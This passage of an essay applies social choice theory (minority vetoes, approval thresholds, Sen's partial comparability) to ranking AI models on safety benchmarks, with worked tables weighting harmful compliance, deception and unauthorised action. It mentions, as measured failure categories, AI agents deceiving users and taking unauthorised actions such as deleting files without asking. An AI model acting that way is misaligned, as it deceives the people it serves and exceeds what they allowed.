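A refusal can also be about consent. A customer may object to an agent that deletes files without asking, even if the customer is better off on average. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) studies rules for such cases. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. The rule then returns every option that is acceptable to society as a whole, which may be all of them or none.

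One of their rules gives minorities a veto. A group can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and the share of options that they all prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the population. Ines is a third of the evaluators, so Ines can block a model only if Ines prefers more than two thirds of the models to it. Ines prefers two of the three models to C, which is exactly two thirds, so Ines cannot block C. If model D, with its failure rates of 2, 40 and 3 percent, rejoins the comparison, Ines gives it a total of 57, which is better than C's 90.5. Ines then prefers three of the four models to C and can block it, although C has not changed.

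Dong and colleagues prove that, under a few mild conditions, the only rules that judge each option independently of the others are approval thresholds, such as "at least half must accept it". A threshold of one half would keep D from affecting C, but it would let a majority overrule a minority who refuse. The group therefore has to choose between protecting people who refuse a trade and judging each model independently. Either way, the group gets a list of acceptable models, not a ranking.

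### Sen's partial comparability

Severity weights can be rough, although the arguments so far have assumed that evaluators must either agree on exact weights or use none. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) points out that when each option does better in some respect, the options stay unranked until someone judges how important those respects are. Sen had already shown in his 1970 paper on partial comparability that this judgement need not be exact.

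Sen's best-known example, repeated in his Nobel lecture (Sen, 1999), is the emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. We can tell that the Romans together lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with each Roman's suffering.

*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) summarises the mathematics of inexact weights. Society compares options by a weighted sum of people's welfare, but knows only that the correct weights lie in a given set. It ranks one option above another if the first has a higher sum for all weights in the set. This rule ranks more pairs than unanimity does and fewer than exact weights would.

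For the three models, fix harmful compliance and deception at 1 and let w be the weight of unauthorised action. The totals are

A: 31 + w, B: 14 + 2w, C: 30 + 0.5w.

B is ahead of C when w is below 16/1.5, or about 10.7, and ahead of A when w is below 17. C is ahead of A for every w.

| Range for w | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | B ahead of C, C ahead of A, B ahead of A |
| 1 to 15 | B ahead of A, C ahead of A |
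| 1 to 20 | C ahead of A |
| Zero upwards, without limit | C ahead of A |

A scorer who is sure only that an unauthorised action is between 1 and 10 times as bad as a lie can therefore publish the complete order B, C, A. If the upper limit is 20 instead, the scorer can no longer make two of the three comparisons. The last row describes a scorer who won't weigh unauthorised actions against anything else but counts a lie and a harmful answer as equally bad. For this scorer, C is still safer than A because it has fewer unauthorised actions and a lower combined total of lies and harmful answers.

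The table accounts only for uncertainty about the weights. C's lead over A is at most about 1.4 standard errors for any value of w, so a scorer should want more trials before relying on it.

#### Several uncertain weights

The method also works when more than one weight is uncertain. A model's total changes in a straight line as any weight changes, so a model that is ahead at every corner of the range is ahead everywhere inside it. Suppose deception stays at 1, harmful compliance lies between 1 and 2, and unauthorised action between 1 and 10. There are four corners to check:

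| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 32 | 16 | 30.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 33 | 20 | 40.5 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 41 | 34 | 35 |
| 2, 1, 10 | 42 | 38 | 45 |

B comes first in every row, while A and C change places. The weights are therefore precise enough for a buyer who wants only the safest model, but not for an organisation that wants to publish second place. Narrowing the range of weights never reduces the number of pairs it settles, and may increase it. *Reconciling Interpersonal Comparability and the Intensity of Preference for the Utility Sum-Rule* (1996) likewise shows that adding up welfare becomes more decisive as the range of values people may have is restricted.

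Some work on AI benchmarks already includes simple versions of this check. The study of enterprise systems recalculated its scores with uniform weights and with one other set, and the order it tested did not change. *Thinking Like a Botanist* tried three alternatives and reports rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with its original ranking. But a high correlation can hide a change in first place, which matters most. With six models, swapping the top two still leaves a correlation of 0.94. A buyer would get more use from a list of the pairs of models that keep their order under every set of weights.

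*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) comes closer to such a list. It ranks six models by how often they give harmful answers, using 12 versions of the instructions to the AI model that grades the answers. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, and most reversals were among the other four. The study varies the grading instructions, not the weights, but a scorer could report the effect of changing the weights in the same way.

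### Defending the range

A range needs a justification as much as a single weight does. If the upper limit for unauthorised action rises from 10 to 11, the scorer can no longer say that B is the safest, because C's total is then 35.5 and B's is 36. A scorer who has seen the failure rates could pick the limit that gives the answer they prefer, so it is better to publish the range before the results.

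Evidence about harm can justify a narrower range of weights. In the dollar example, the weight ranges from 1 to 20 because we don't know whether one unauthorised action in 200 goes wrong or one in ten. If an audit of real incidents shows that at most one in 20 does, the average cost of an unauthorised action is at most $20 and the range becomes 1 to 10. Every weight in that range puts the three models in the same order, so nobody needs to find the exact weight to rank them.

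Disagreement about values is harder to narrow. Evaluators can state their own uncertainty, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest accepting imprecise ratings such as "between 7 and 9", but the scorer still has to combine the ranges. If the scorer includes every evaluator's weights and all mixtures of them, the scorer can rank exactly those pairs of models on which all the evaluators agree. Ines, Omar and Ruth do not agree on any pair, so the scorer could not rank any of the models, and in a larger panel one person with extreme weights could block almost every comparison. Keeping only the weights that all the evaluators accept gives a narrower range, which may be empty. A panel could leave out the most extreme tenth of its members' weights on each side, provided it adopts that rule before anyone knows which models the rule would favour.

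The same approach can cover disagreement about the formula. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) develops incomplete rankings for cases such as climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. Scorers of AI safety may similarly disagree about which power to raise the failure rates to before adding them. With equal weights, B comes first at every power from 0.5 to 2, so scorers who choose different powers in that range can still agree on the safest model, though not on whether A or C comes second.
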